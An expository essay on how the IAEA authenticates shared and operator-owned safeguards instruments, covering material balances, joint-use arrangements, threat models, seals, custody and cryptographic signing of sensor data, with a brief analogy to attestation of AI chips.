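# How the IAEA Authenticates Shared and Operator-Supplied Safeguards Equipment, and What It Implies for Evidence from AI Chips

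## Nuclear inspectors and the instruments they do not own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to weapons. The measures it uses are called safeguards. Much of the work consists of comparing what a plant claims to hold with what inspectors can count, weigh and analyse. The instruments often belong to the plant. An inspector who reads a weight from a scale that the plant bought, installed and calibrated has to decide whether that reading is evidence or only the plant's claim in another form.

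AI chips raise the same question. To identify the chips or check their state, a regulator would read signed reports (remote attestations) from hardware that the chipmaker designed.

### Who declares and who checks

The operator is the company that runs the plant. It keeps the accounts of its nuclear material and measures that material for its own purposes, because plutonium and enriched uranium are valuable and dangerous. The State authority, the national body above the operator, accounts for nuclear material in its country and reports to the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, States without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

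In the European Union, much of the State authority's job falls to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose safeguards the European Commission runs. Euratom has its own inspectors in the same plants as the IAEA's, but it also keeps the regional nuclear material accounts that the IAEA has to verify. IAEA inspectors can therefore work beside Euratom inspectors and still have to reach findings that do not rely on what their Euratom colleagues tell them.

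The operator measures its nuclear material and records the results, and the State authority reports the figures to the IAEA. Under the usual form of agreement, the authority reports inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month and a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. IAEA inspectors then use the plant's records to work out how much material should be there. Next, they take their own measurements and, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, compare them with the declared figures and the operator's records. Statisticians test whether measurement error can explain the differences. The IAEA draws its conclusion only after these steps, and the conclusion must be independent, meaning that the IAEA can defend it without relying on the party it inspected.

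The operator weighs a container on the plant's scale and declares the result, which is acceptable because a declaration is supposed to be the operator's own statement. The inspector may then check the declaration by weighing the container again on the same scale. If the operator's good faith is the only reason to trust the scale, the second reading adds nothing to the first.

### How much material, and how small an error

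How accurate a measurement must be depends on how small an amount of material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium of lower enrichment. These figures allow for processing losses, so they are larger than the amount in a finished weapon.

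Inspectors look for a missing quantity of this size with a material balance, an account drawn up for one area of a plant over one period:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

Here PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. In plants that handle powders and liquids, it is practically never zero, because every term carries measurement error and some material stays behind in pipes and vessels. The test is then whether MUF is larger than error can explain, and the usual alarm level is two or three standard deviations.

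For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing plants), the expected uncertainty of the balance is 1 per cent, a benchmark that dates from the 1970s. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review for the US Department of Energy, puts the output of a small German plant at Karlsruhe at around 300 kg of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 3 kg, so a loss of 8 kg in a single yearly balance would lie about 2.7 standard deviations from zero. That would trigger the looser alarm but not the stricter one. The review also describes Barnwell, an American plant of the late 1970s with a capacity of 5 tonnes of fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year. If its fuel had held as much plutonium per tonne as Karlsruhe's, it would have produced 10 to 12.5 tonnes a year, and 1 per cent of that is 100 to 125 kg, or more than twelve significant quantities.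 These are rough figures, since a plant can close its balance more than once a year and instruments have improved. The IAEA later faced the same problem at a large plant, Rokkasho in Japan.

So a cheat at a large plant would need only a small falsification. At a plant the size of Barnwell, a product scale that read 0.1 per cent too high would cover the loss of 10 kg or more in a year. Repeated weighing on the same scale would not reveal the error, because it would be the same each time.

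Suppose a plant's records list eight containers with 10 kg of plutonium in each, and someone at the plant removes 1 kg from every container without changing the records. The books still balance, so MUF is zero. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, after the statistic D, which projects the differences between operators' and inspectors' values onto a whole group of items. Inspectors can detect it only by measuring the containers and finding 9 kg where the records list 10, which reveals that 8 kg, a whole significant quantity, is missing. But if they use the plant's scale, and the plant has set it to show 10 kg, every difference is zero. Inspectors also calculate MUF from their own measurements, but they must use the operator's figure for anything they haven't measured. An inspector with a falsified scale is in much the same position, except that the paperwork shows a measurement.

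The IAEA checks operators' measuring systems, for instance by testing them on standards that it supplies. This catches a badly calibrated scale. It protects less well against a scale that runs software, which could read correctly during the test and falsely a week later.

### Two senses of authentication

Safeguards specialists call the remedy authentication, a term that covers two jobs. Equipment authentication is assurance that an instrument is the one the inspectorate approved, that it works as approved, and that nobody has altered it. Data authentication, now provided by cryptography, is assurance that a reading came from a given sensor at a given time and that nobody has changed it since.

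The IAEA's glossary draws the line somewhat differently. It has a single entry for authentication measures, which give assurance that information from a piece of safeguards equipment "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". Other entries cover the equipment itself. Validation confirms that an instrument has the required design features and functions safely and securely. Authorization, which can only follow validation, confirms that the instrument's results are fit for use in verification. Another entry covers security critical components, the parts on which an instrument's security depends. If such a component is compromised, the IAEA cannot authenticate the information or use it for independent measurements. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, by Keith Tolk and Peter Merkle of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States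 and Massimo Aparo of the IAEA, explicitly separates measures that apply to the equipment from measures that apply to its data.

One job cannot stand in for the other. Suppose a scale contains a key that digitally signs each weight. If an operator tampers with the load cell, the part that turns weight into an electrical signal, the scale will sign a false number and the signature will still be valid. If an accurate scale instead sends unsigned readings over an ordinary cable, the weight is correct when it leaves the scale but could be altered before it reaches the inspector's computer. The first failure is worse because the signature makes the false number look trustworthy.

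Both jobs burden the plant. Tolk and colleagues write that the measures require IAEA staff to have direct physical and electronic access to the equipment and "severely limit" the operator's own access. These limits matter little to the operator when the equipment is a camera that belongs to the IAEA, but they are a real imposition when it is a scale that the plant needs all day and its technicians expect to open when it drifts.

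### Who owns the instrument and who can open it

How much authentication an inspectorate can do therefore depends a good deal on who owns the instrument. It is easiest when the inspectorate does, as with the IAEA's active seals. In these seals, a battery-powered circuit monitors a loop, often of fibre-optic cable, that holds a container or door shut, and logs every opening and closing. The IAEA chooses the design and can check the seal on site or, in some cases, remotely. But the seal operates in the operator's building with no inspector present, so its identity and data need cryptographic protection.

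Some instruments belong jointly to two inspectorates, or belong to one and are regularly used by the other. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they would use common equipment, schedule inspections jointly and share data. The aim was to save the IAEA money and effort while still letting it verify independently. The IAEA normally checks some types of passive seal, which have no electronics, at its headquarters, but for seals approved for joint use the two parties can agree on another place. Neither inspectorate runs the plant, so neither has the operator's motive to hide a loss. But each has to worry that the other could open a housing, handle a key or lose track of a seal, and that its own finding would then depend on the other's care.

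When the operator owns an instrument, the inspectorate can ask for a copy of its signal. On a scale, for example, a branch in the output line sends each reading both to the plant's control system and to a device that the inspectors control, which signs its copy. The Enhanced Data Authentication System, which its developers tried at a British fuel plant, is one such device. After the branch, the operator can't change the inspectors' copy without leaving a trace, but this doesn't protect against tampering before the branch, in the scale itself.

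The last kind is the operator's instrument with no protection at all. Inspectors at the Karlsruhe plant made heavy use of such instruments, copying by hand the readings of pen-and-paper chart recorders for 25 selected tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that on a number of occasions this record helped to resolve discrepancies or confirm what the operator had declared. They concede that the data were unauthenticated, but argue that an operator would have needed great effort to falsify several recorders by hand so that the curves still agreed. That is a fair argument for Karlsruhe, where an inspector could see the state of the plant at a glance. It does not carry over easily to a digital database, where one program could alter all the readings consistently without that effort.

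The IAEA's term "joint-use equipment" covers more than one category in this scheme. It applies to any safeguards equipment that the IAEA has authorized for shared use with a State authority, a regional authority or an operator, under a written Joint Use Arrangement and a separate approval procedure.

Inspectors cannot own all the instruments they use in modern plants, though they might prefer to. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, a presentation by Sandia and the IAEA, Tolk and Zendel (2009) explain that automated plants need sophisticated and often expensive instruments deep inside the process areas, and that sharing them becomes "the only viable solution" if safeguards are to be both effective and efficient. Tolk and Zendel had an interest in joint use, but their technical point is hard to dispute. There may be room for only one detector around a given pipe, and nobody can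 add a second after the cell has become radioactive.

### West Valley

The IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant shows how verification works when inspectors have almost no equipment of their own. Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, had opened the plant near West Valley, New York, in April 1966. The United States had voluntarily placed a few power reactors under IAEA safeguards, including the Yankee reactor in Massachusetts, and inspectors followed Yankee's spent fuel to West Valley. According to the IAEA's account at the time, *More Experience in Safeguards*, Yankee made about 100 kg of plutonium a year, or about twelve significant quantities.

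According to Ehinger and Johnson's review, the IAEA followed two fuel campaigns, and its inspectors lived near the plant during each one and were on call for the important measurements. They "mostly just watched" the operator's staff and wrote down their own readings from the operator's instruments. The review puts "independent" in quotation marks when it mentions those readings. The inspectors could do little else because the plant measured the volume of liquid in its tanks with water manometers, methods for measuring nuclear material without taking a sample were at an early stage, and analysts who measured plutonium by counting alpha particles had to assume its isotopic composition from earlier analyses.

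Accounts from the period sound more confident. Sharpe (1968), writing from the IAEA in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*, gives the aim as independently verified data on input, output and known waste losses, together with surveillance to make sure that all the fuel went into the process and that plutonium left only by the official exits. The agency's own account lists verifying quantities and analysing samples among the inspectors' tasks. These accounts may describe the same events as the later review. An inspector who reads the operator's manometer and writes down the figure has verified a quantity in one sense, and Sharpe had no reason to explain in a 1968 abstract whether inspectors also measured it independently. The evidence that inspectors did little but watch comes from a review some forty years later, so it is probably right to say only that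 they mostly watched.

The review's date for the first inspection also needs correcting, from 1969 to 1967. Sharpe reports that inspectors were at the plant from 27 July to 23 September 1967 and that the safeguarded fuel entered the process on 8 August. Downing (1968), writing from the US Atomic Energy Commission, also gives August and September 1967 in *International Inspections in the U. S*. The second campaign may have taken place in 1969, but these accounts are not enough to establish that.

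Other people at West Valley already had a better method. The plant reprocessed fuel for paying customers and had to report to each of them how much material it had recovered and lost, as the basis for settling the bill. Customers sent agents to witness the measurements, and over the years these agents began taking diluted samples away for their own laboratories to analyse. According to the review, the IAEA's later practice grew out of this habit. The agency sent samples to its laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and eventually used a laboratory on the site of the plant.

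They conclude from West Valley that inspectors needed more independent verification measurements, and add that moving in that direction took many years of development. The second weakness they find is that Nuclear Fuel Services had built and started the plant before inspectors had any say in its instruments. For years afterwards, a State did not have to send the IAEA a new plant's design information until six months before start-up, so any equipment inspectors asked for had to go into a finished building.

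## The rules for sharing an instrument: approval, assumed adversary, seals and custody

At West Valley, the IAEA's inspectors had no measurements of their own and no say in the plant's instruments. The safeguards agreements of the 1970s gave the IAEA a clear right to make its own measurements, but also required it to rely on the State's accounting as far as it could and to avoid interfering with the plant's operation. Sharing an instrument is an attempt to give the IAEA its own measurements within those limits, and the rules for sharing are strict.

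### What the model agreement requires

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The Board of Governors, through which member States oversee the IAEA, asked the Director General to use the text as the basis for negotiating with States that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The model binds a State only through the agreement that State signs.

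Paragraph 7 requires each State to maintain a system that accounts for and controls its nuclear material (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The IAEA verifies that system's findings. Its verification must include "independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency" and take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must "make full use of the State's system" and "avoid unnecessary duplication" of the State's own activities.

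An inspector who weighs a container that the operator has already weighed duplicates the operator's work, but paragraph 7 requires such independent measurements. Paragraph 31 rules out only "unnecessary" duplication, and neither paragraph defines that word. Paragraph 31 does give a little guidance by applying "pursuant to paragraph 7", so the duty to avoid duplication presumably stops where it would leave no independent measurement. The IAEA seems to read it that way. Its guide for States on inspections quotes the sentence on independent measurements beside its account of how inspectors weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples for chemical analysis.

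Other provisions favour sharing. Paragraph 4 requires the IAEA to avoid "undue interference" in a State's peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of its plants. Paragraph 6 calls for "optimum cost-effectiveness" and for the use of instruments at selected points in the flow of material. Under paragraph 15, the IAEA pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. A second scale beside the operator's would take up space in the plant and cost the IAEA money.

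Tolk and Zendel cite paragraphs 7 and 31 together as a "legal commitment", but they quote only the words about full use and duplication, not the sentence on independent measurements. Ten years later, another Sandia presentation, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019), called the same words a legal commitment "to jointly use equipment". This goes further than the text, since neither paragraph mentions shared equipment. Paragraph 32 supports their reading better, because it makes a measurement system part of what the State must set up, so "full use" of the State's system could include its instruments. But the IAEA can make full use of an operator's measurements without adopting the operator's scale, by testing how good the measurements are and comparing its own results with them. The model agreement therefore gives the IAEA good reasons to share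 instruments but doesn't oblige it to.

### Reasons for and against sharing

Tolk and Zendel give four reasons for sharing instruments. Equipment from the State or the operator may give the IAEA data that would be harder or impossible to get with strictly independent equipment. The partners can split the cost of buying, maintaining and running an instrument. The plant may find safeguards less of a burden if inspectors use equipment it has already installed. Inspectors and technicians may also receive less radiation.

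Money is an important factor in sharing instruments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, reports in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) that the IAEA's Secretariat has often had to make up for a static budget by using its resources better. Finch and colleagues write that more plants are coming under safeguards, many of them large and automated, without a proportional increase in the budget.

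The reasons against sharing are mostly about independence. Tolk and Zendel warn that sharing may cast doubt on the independence of the IAEA's conclusions, and that the integrity and authenticity of the data may be hard to ensure. They add that safeguards may become easier to defeat if the operator or the State authority knows exactly how well an instrument performs, or can see its data directly. Finally, they warn that authentication may cost so much that separate equipment would have been cheaper. Whether sharing saves money therefore depends heavily on whether designers planned for authentication from the start, because adding it to a finished plant is expensive.

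Finch and colleagues add that some of the operator's data may be commercially sensitive. They propose to avoid this problem by choosing carefully where to share, and give the example of an encapsulation plant, where machines seal spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Nobody will be able to measure that fuel again, so inspectors badly need to know which assemblies went into which canister. The plant's cranes and hoists could record the mass of whatever they lift, and a record of masses and movements is unlikely to contain trade secrets. This approach deals well with confidentiality but does little for the worry about independence, since the cranes would still belong to the operator.

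### How an arrangement gets approved

The agreement that sets the terms for sharing is the Joint Use Arrangement. In its glossary the IAEA defines it as a set of documents with procedures for the equipment and any additional measures needed to keep the IAEA's activities and conclusions independent. Nobody in these accounts numbers the steps, but they fall in roughly this order:

1. The IAEA gets involved while the plant and the instrument are still being designed. Tolk and Zendel give two purposes: to make sure that the design meets the IAEA's needs for authentication, and to reduce the effect on the partner.
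2. The IAEA validates the instrument, including the assembled system, even if it has already validated each component.
3. The IAEA authorizes the instrument for use in inspections. Before it does so, it needs a study of how someone could deceive or alter the equipment. Tolk and colleagues describe two forms: a vulnerability review by the IAEA's own experts, or a vulnerability assessment by an outside party.
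4. Analysts carry out a further vulnerability study of the system as the partners will actually use it.
5. Everyone who will share the equipment joins the arrangement. Finch and colleagues list the IAEA, the State authority, the operator and any regional authority, such as Euratom or ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina.
6. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, approves the arrangement.

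The fourth step is still needed after the third because sharing changes what the other side can do. Suppose a radiation detector is in a room that only IAEA staff enter, and only the IAEA receives its data. If the same detector is moved to the operator's process hall and the operator gets a copy of its readings, the hardware is unchanged, but the operator now works beside it every day. The operator can also see when the detector stops working, an ability that Tolk and Zendel single out as a particular problem for shared seals.

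If shared equipment cannot meet the requirements, Tolk and Zendel write, the parties must agree, case by case, on adequate additional measures to compensate. The IAEA might also use data from an operator's instrument that cannot fully qualify for joint use, provided that other measures can ensure that the data are authentic. A weaker category covers an operator's "non-trusted" equipment, which would include the chart recorders at Karlsruhe. Inspectors may use readings from such equipment as additional information, to see whether they are consistent with everything else.

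The case-by-case clause is the loosest part of the scheme. Tolk and Zendel do not say what counts as adequate, so in practice much depends on how demanding the Deputy Director General is. Without the clause, though, the rule would be hard to apply, because it would exclude most plants built before anyone thought about authentication.

### What has changed since 2009

The policy behind these rules took effect on 26 April 2006, before Tolk and Zendel's 2009 presentation. Tolk and colleagues cite it as Policy Paper 20, on joint use between the IAEA and "an external party". In 2019, Finch and colleagues still took the benefits and most of the drawbacks they listed from the 2009 presentation, and named the Deputy Director General as the person who gives approval. It isn't clear whether Policy Paper 20 remains in force. The nearest thing to a current public statement of policy is the IAEA's 2022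 glossary, together with design guidance from 2025.

The 2022 definitions keep the structure but tie authorization more closely to the particular case. In 2009, the study of the shared system was in addition to the instrument's authorization. Now the authorization includes the specific joint-use case and covers only the scenarios that the Joint Use Arrangement describes. Under this wording, a detector that the IAEA has cleared for sharing with a State authority is not automatically cleared for sharing with the operator. This may only put existing practice into words, but it is a firmer statement than Tolk and Zendel's.

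The term "vulnerability assessment" has become looser. Tolk and colleagues used it for work by an outside party and called the IAEA's own work a review. The glossary has a single entry, which defines a vulnerability assessment as a formal evaluation that consists of a review by the IAEA "and/or by external experts", so an assessment need not involve any outsider.

The glossary's rule on compromised security critical components is compatible with the freedom to compensate for shortfalls because the two apply to different situations. If an instrument has a weak enclosure, its readings may still be genuine, and extra checks can support them. But once the IAEA knows that a critical component is compromised, it can no longer count the instrument's readings as its own evidence.

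The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) says that safeguards by design, in which designers think about inspections before they fix a plant's layout, makes joint use easier to consider. The process is voluntary and adds no new requirements. States do have to submit provisional design information as soon as they decide to build or authorize a nuclear plant, so the IAEA learns about new plants far earlier than it did at the time of West Valley. But to have a say in a plant's instruments, it still depends largely on the operator's willingness to talk.

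### The adversary the IAEA plans for

A vulnerability study must assume an opponent, which Tolk and colleagues identify as the operator, supported by the host nation. Tolk and Zendel call this opponent the "National Level Threat". It knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret cryptographic keys, and it can probably obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on. It has plenty of time, a nation's computing power, specialists and factories, and complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the cables.

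This severe assumption treats the State authority as a possible adversary, even though the authority's job is to regulate the operator. It follows from the purpose of safeguards. The State promises not to divert nuclear material, and a government that decided to break that promise would control the plant, the regulator and the customs service. A threat model that assumed the regulator was independent would fail in the most important case, when the State itself is diverting material.

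If the opponent has all this, only the keys and whatever is inside the enclosure remain to defend, and nearly all the rules on custody exist to protect one or the other. Tolk and Zendel note that an opponent could also alter the conditions under which an instrument measures, so that an instrument nobody has touched would give a misleading result. An enclosure can't prevent this, so inspectors need other evidence, such as surveillance of the area around the instrument or a second kind of measurement.

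The assumed adversary also seems to conflict with one argument against sharing. Tolk and Zendel count it as a drawback that partners learn exactly how well the equipment performs, but the adversary they plan for already knows this, so under their threat model the partner's knowledge adds no risk. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates keys from physical limits. An inspectorate can replace a leaked key more easily than it can change the smallest loss a detector can register, and an adversary who knows that figure has learned something useful. Still, for equipment that meets the standard, the serious drawback of sharing is probably the partner's access to the data rather than to the design.

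### Enclosures, seals and custody

The instrument has to sit inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. Tolk and colleagues say the enclosure should contain the sensors, the cables that carry raw data, the cabinets that process data before it is signed, the stored keys, and every other component on which security depends. Its main purpose is to leave evidence if someone gets in, rather than to keep people out, so a locked cabinet is not enough unless the IAEA has certified the lock and cabinet for the purpose or has equivalent protection in place. The IAEA's current definition of tamper indication covers physical and electronic evidence of both attempted and successful tampering.

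Evidence of tampering is only useful if someone looks for it. Tolk and colleagues call for a plan under which inspectors examine all the tamper-indicating surfaces, partly on a schedule and partly at random. Plant staff have to escort the inspector on each visit, and the plant may have to put up scaffolding to reach some surfaces. Every metre of protected cable therefore adds work for years, which is why Tolk and Zendel want designers to keep the protected surface small. The most effective way to do that is to sign the data cryptographically close to the sensor, because the cable beyond that point no longer needs the same protection.

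A seal holds the enclosure shut. The IAEA's definition of a seal covers the containment, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself, and inspectors have to examine all three. An intact seal on a bracket that someone could unscrew from the wall would prove very little. The IAEA's 2025 guidance therefore asks that attachment points be part of the mechanical structure, not be welded on afterwards, and not be removable without detection or without breaking the seal. In its guide for States, the IAEA prefers attaching seals to large fixed parts of the building, which are difficult or impossible to move. If a container has no suitable place for a seal, someone may have to drill holes in it. That takes a long time and can affect the container's certification, so the IAEA advises plants to think about seals when they choose the container.

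The seals on a shared instrument may be the IAEA's own or common seals that the partners use together. Either way, the other party cannot access the equipment unless the IAEA is present.

Custody begins before the instrument reaches the plant and ends only after it has left. Tolk and colleagues require an enclosure whenever unauthorized people might gain access, including during shipment, storage anywhere the IAEA has not approved, installation, routine use and decommissioning. Without an enclosure, they say, an opponent could subtly change hardware or software, or extract information, without anyone knowing. If an instrument spends a week unprotected in a warehouse, the inspectorate has to establish its authenticity again, however well it is protected afterwards.

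Where possible, the instrument should also monitor itself for tampering, as Tolk and Zendel ask. Tolk and colleagues prefer several layers of active detection to passive surfaces that somebody has to inspect. If the active layers are good enough, inspectors may need to examine the surfaces physically only when something looks wrong. Such equipment also reports on its own condition, such as whether it is working normally. The IAEA wants these reports at regular intervals so that it can deal with a failure or an intrusion promptly.

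Seals also break by accident, and plants sometimes have to break them in an emergency. The IAEA requires notification by the fastest means available, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A broken seal does not necessarily mean that material is missing, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. Tolk and colleagues require the instrument's security plan to include recovery, the steps the IAEA would take to re-establish the authenticity of a system that someone may have compromised. Until those steps are complete, it is safest to treat the readings like those of any other operator's instrument.

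### Software, calibration and repair

A software update can also change an instrument's behaviour without anyone opening a cable duct. In 2008 Tolk and colleagues wrote that the partner would need the IAEA's advance approval for upgrades and software changes, and that IAEA staff would "likely" carry them out. A year later Tolk and Zendel wrote, without that qualifier, that the IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and patch. A large modification can also trigger a new vulnerability study, because the earlier study examined the system as it was before the change.

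The rule can delay security fixes, a problem neither presentation discusses. When the manufacturer publishes a fix for a serious flaw, the operator is not allowed to install it, and the IAEA has to examine the fix and find a way to apply it. Until then, a system designed to withstand a national adversary is running software with a publicly known weakness. Remote access can shorten the delay. Tolk and colleagues write that if the operator agrees to a protected network link, the IAEA may be able to maintain the equipment and install patches without sending anyone. The IAEA's glossary also mentions remote maintenance, though only "in certain cases". Remote access requires a permanent connection from outside into equipment at the plant, which some operators may well dislike more than a visit.

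The parties need to agree specifically on calibration, because whoever calibrates an instrument determines what number it reports for a given signal. Tolk and Zendel say only that the Joint Use Arrangement should settle how to do it, along with other routine maintenance. The IAEA can partly protect calibration by controlling the standards it supplies for testing. It may store its reference weights and other certified standards at the plant under its own seal.

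IAEA personnel must carry out all maintenance, including repairs, on the components that matter for security. The plant doesn't pay for this work, but it has to wait for them to do it.

### "Why don't you trust us?"

According to Tolk and Zendel, partners in joint-use arrangements are often frustrated by the limits on access and data. Their frustration is reasonable, since an operator may have paid for some or all of the instrument and also provides floor space, power and staff to escort visitors. Suppose the load cell in a shared scale fails on a Friday night. If the scale belonged only to the operator, a technician would open the housing and replace the part. With a shared scale, the technician has to leave the housing shut until someone from the IAEA arrives. In the meantime, the plant must either stop the work that needs the scale or use another one, whose readings do not have the same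 standing with the inspectors.

The operator may not see the readings from a shared instrument at once, and may never see some of them, although they describe its own material. The main reason is that inspectors want the operator's declaration before it learns their measurement results. But a plant may need those readings to run its process, and Tolk and colleagues accept that this can be a real obstacle. If the delay causes the operator significant problems, they write, a Joint Use Arrangement "may not be appropriate". The operator then has to make room for a second instrument, which sharing was supposed to avoid.

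The State also has a complaint. It joined the treaty voluntarily and accepted inspections, and under its safeguards agreement the IAEA is supposed to cooperate with it and avoid undue interference. Yet the IAEA's technical experts tell the State's officials that, for planning purposes, they count as a hostile government with unlimited time and a team of cryptographers, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

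Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust partners ask for would, in many cases, allow them to alter the equipment or the data. A conclusion based on such an instrument would then depend on the partner's honesty, and the IAEA could no longer call it independent. They add that the engineers have no authority to grant such trust without a directive from the Director General, and that without one "the partner must be viewed as a potential adversary". On this view, the classification describes what the partner could do and makes no claim about what it intends.

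They also address whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment. If the protection is inadequate, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". A clean record is useful evidence only if the methods behind it would have revealed an attempt, because an unprotected instrument's record would look the same whether the partner had been honest or had cheated successfully.

Tolk and colleagues offer operators a more practical reason to accept the rules, which is that authentication protects them too. If the IAEA's data are unauthenticated, an error or manipulation by an unknown party could put an honest plant under suspicion of diversion, causing cost and disruption. An operator can defend itself much better if nobody could have changed its readings. The model agreement gives this some legal weight. If the Board of Governors finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion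 has occurred, the Board can take the matter further, but paragraph 19 requires it to consider how much assurance the safeguards measures provided.

The reply is convincing about who may alter an instrument, but less so about how much protection is enough. "I don't know" is a reason for adequate protection, but because some doubt always remains, it can also justify each additional enclosure and visit. In practice, the limit has to come from the duty to avoid undue interference and from the IAEA's budget. The reply also doesn't justify every restriction on reading the data, since seeing a measurement doesn't enable an operator to change it. The case for withholding data depends on whether the operator would see the measurement before submitting a declaration, so it is much weaker once the declaration is in.

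Newer systems may ease part of the complaint. The IAEA's glossary describes a near-real-time system that compares the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment records. It can notify the operator that the IAEA has the data it needs and that the two sets match, so that an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut, can go ahead. The operator doesn't necessarily see the measurements. For an operator mainly worried about delay, this notice could be more useful than the data, but it doesn't help the technician with the broken load cell.

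### Criticism of the seals and of the testing

Published criticism of the IAEA's seals concerns who the adversary is. An article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, complains of a "disturbing tendency", which its writers say they saw first-hand, to use domestic hardware and methods uncritically for monitoring international treaties. Its examples are the metal cup seal and the T-1 seal, which the IAEA adopted after others had developed them for domestic safeguards in the United States.

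The objection is serious, whatever the merits of the two seals. Seals in domestic safeguards guard against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the plant's owner and the government are broadly on the same side. In international safeguards, the owner and the government are the assumed adversary. A seal that is adequate for domestic use may never have had to withstand an adversary with a national laboratory.

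According to the article, staff at the American national laboratories answered that the IAEA adopted the seals only after they had been modified. The writers reply that they examined the modified versions and found the changes very minor. But the size of a modification is a poor measure of how well a seal resists attack, since a small change can be the one that matters. A test of the modified seal against the national-level adversary would settle the question. Tolk and Zendel's rules require vulnerability studies of the equipment against that adversary, so in principle they meet the objection, provided that the IAEA applies them to old designs as strictly as to new ones.

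The value of the studies depends partly on who carries them out. An organization that has chosen an instrument, paid for its development and planned inspections around it has some reason to find it satisfactory. Under the procedure that Tolk and colleagues described, the IAEA could rely on its own experts, so an instrument could enter service before any outsider had tried to defeat it. Finch and colleagues list an independent vulnerability assessment among the conditions for shared equipment, which would close that gap. The 2022 definition does not by itself guarantee one, because it uses "and/or".

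## Proving that data come unaltered from the sensor

A tamper-indicating enclosure protects readings only while they are inside it. They then travel through cables that the IAEA assumes its adversary can reach, and often through a plant or public network. Data authentication uses cryptography to protect them in transit, even if the adversary handles every message.

### From a reading to a signed record

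An instrument produces an authenticated record, and an inspector checks it, in these steps:

1. The sensor takes a reading $x$, such as a weight.
2. Electronics inside the enclosure join the reading to the device's identifier, $\mathrm{ID}$, and the time, $t$. A running number, $n$, is a sensible addition.
3. The electronics calculate a signature, $s$, from the whole message with a secret key, $sk$, which they keep inside the enclosure.
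4. The device sends the message and the signature over whatever cable or network is available.
5. The inspector's computer, perhaps weeks later, checks the signature with a matching key, $pk$, which need not be secret.

In symbols, with $\|$ for writing one item after another:

$$m = \mathrm{ID}\,\|\,t\,\|\,n\,\|\,x, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m,s) = \text{accept or reject}$$

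The signature depends on every digit of $m$, so the check fails if anyone changes a digit on the way. Because the device signs the items together, the check also fails if an operator attaches a genuine weight to a different day or scale.

A valid signature does not show that a record is new. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, by Gustavus Simmons, separates the aim of establishing who originated a message from that of establishing that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it. Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia, the laboratory where much of the IAEA's authentication work later took place. If someone resends last month's record today, its signature is still valid, so the inspector also has to check the time or the running number. The clock needs protection too, because the operator can set $t$ if the device takes the time from the plant's network.

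The scheme above uses a pair of keys, but a single secret key can also authenticate data. The device and the inspector both hold the key $K$. The device calculates a short tag from the message and $K$, and the inspector's computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. This is quick and works well against an operator who doesn't know $K$. But anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Suppose the IAEA shows its Board of Governors a record of 300 kg for a drum that the operator declared at 320 kg. The operator can reply that someone at the IAEA forged it, and the tag would not disprove this.

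With a public-key signature, only the holder of $sk$ can produce a valid record, and that key never has to leave the instrument. The operator, the State and the Board can all check the record without being able to forge one. This partly supports the claim by Tolk and colleagues that authentication protects operators as well as inspectors, since an honest operator can show that a damaging record is not genuine.

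### Where signing starts

Tolk and Zendel state the main rule in one line: authentication must happen before an adversary can modify the data. The rule is easy to break by accident because a reading goes through several forms before it becomes a number in kilograms. In an electronic scale, the load $w$ on the platform produces a small voltage $v$ in the load cell. A converter turns the voltage into a raw number $d$, and a processor applies the calibration to get the weight $x$:

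$$w \;\to\; v \;\to\; d \;\to\; x \;\to\; (m, s)$$

The signature protects the data only after they are signed. If the signing electronics sit in a cabinet ten metres from the load cell, someone can add a small voltage to the cable between them. The device will then sign a false weight, and the signature will still pass the inspector's check.

Poland, Drayer and colleagues at Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States designed a signing device for shared instruments. In *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Joint Use Safeguards Applications* (2013), they ask for authentication as close to the sensor as possible.

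If the device signs only $x$, the inspector has to accept whatever calibration the processor applied. If it also signs $d$, the inspector can redo the conversion with constants from the IAEA's own test. This would not help against a false voltage, but it would keep the operator from falsifying the result by altering the processor's arithmetic.

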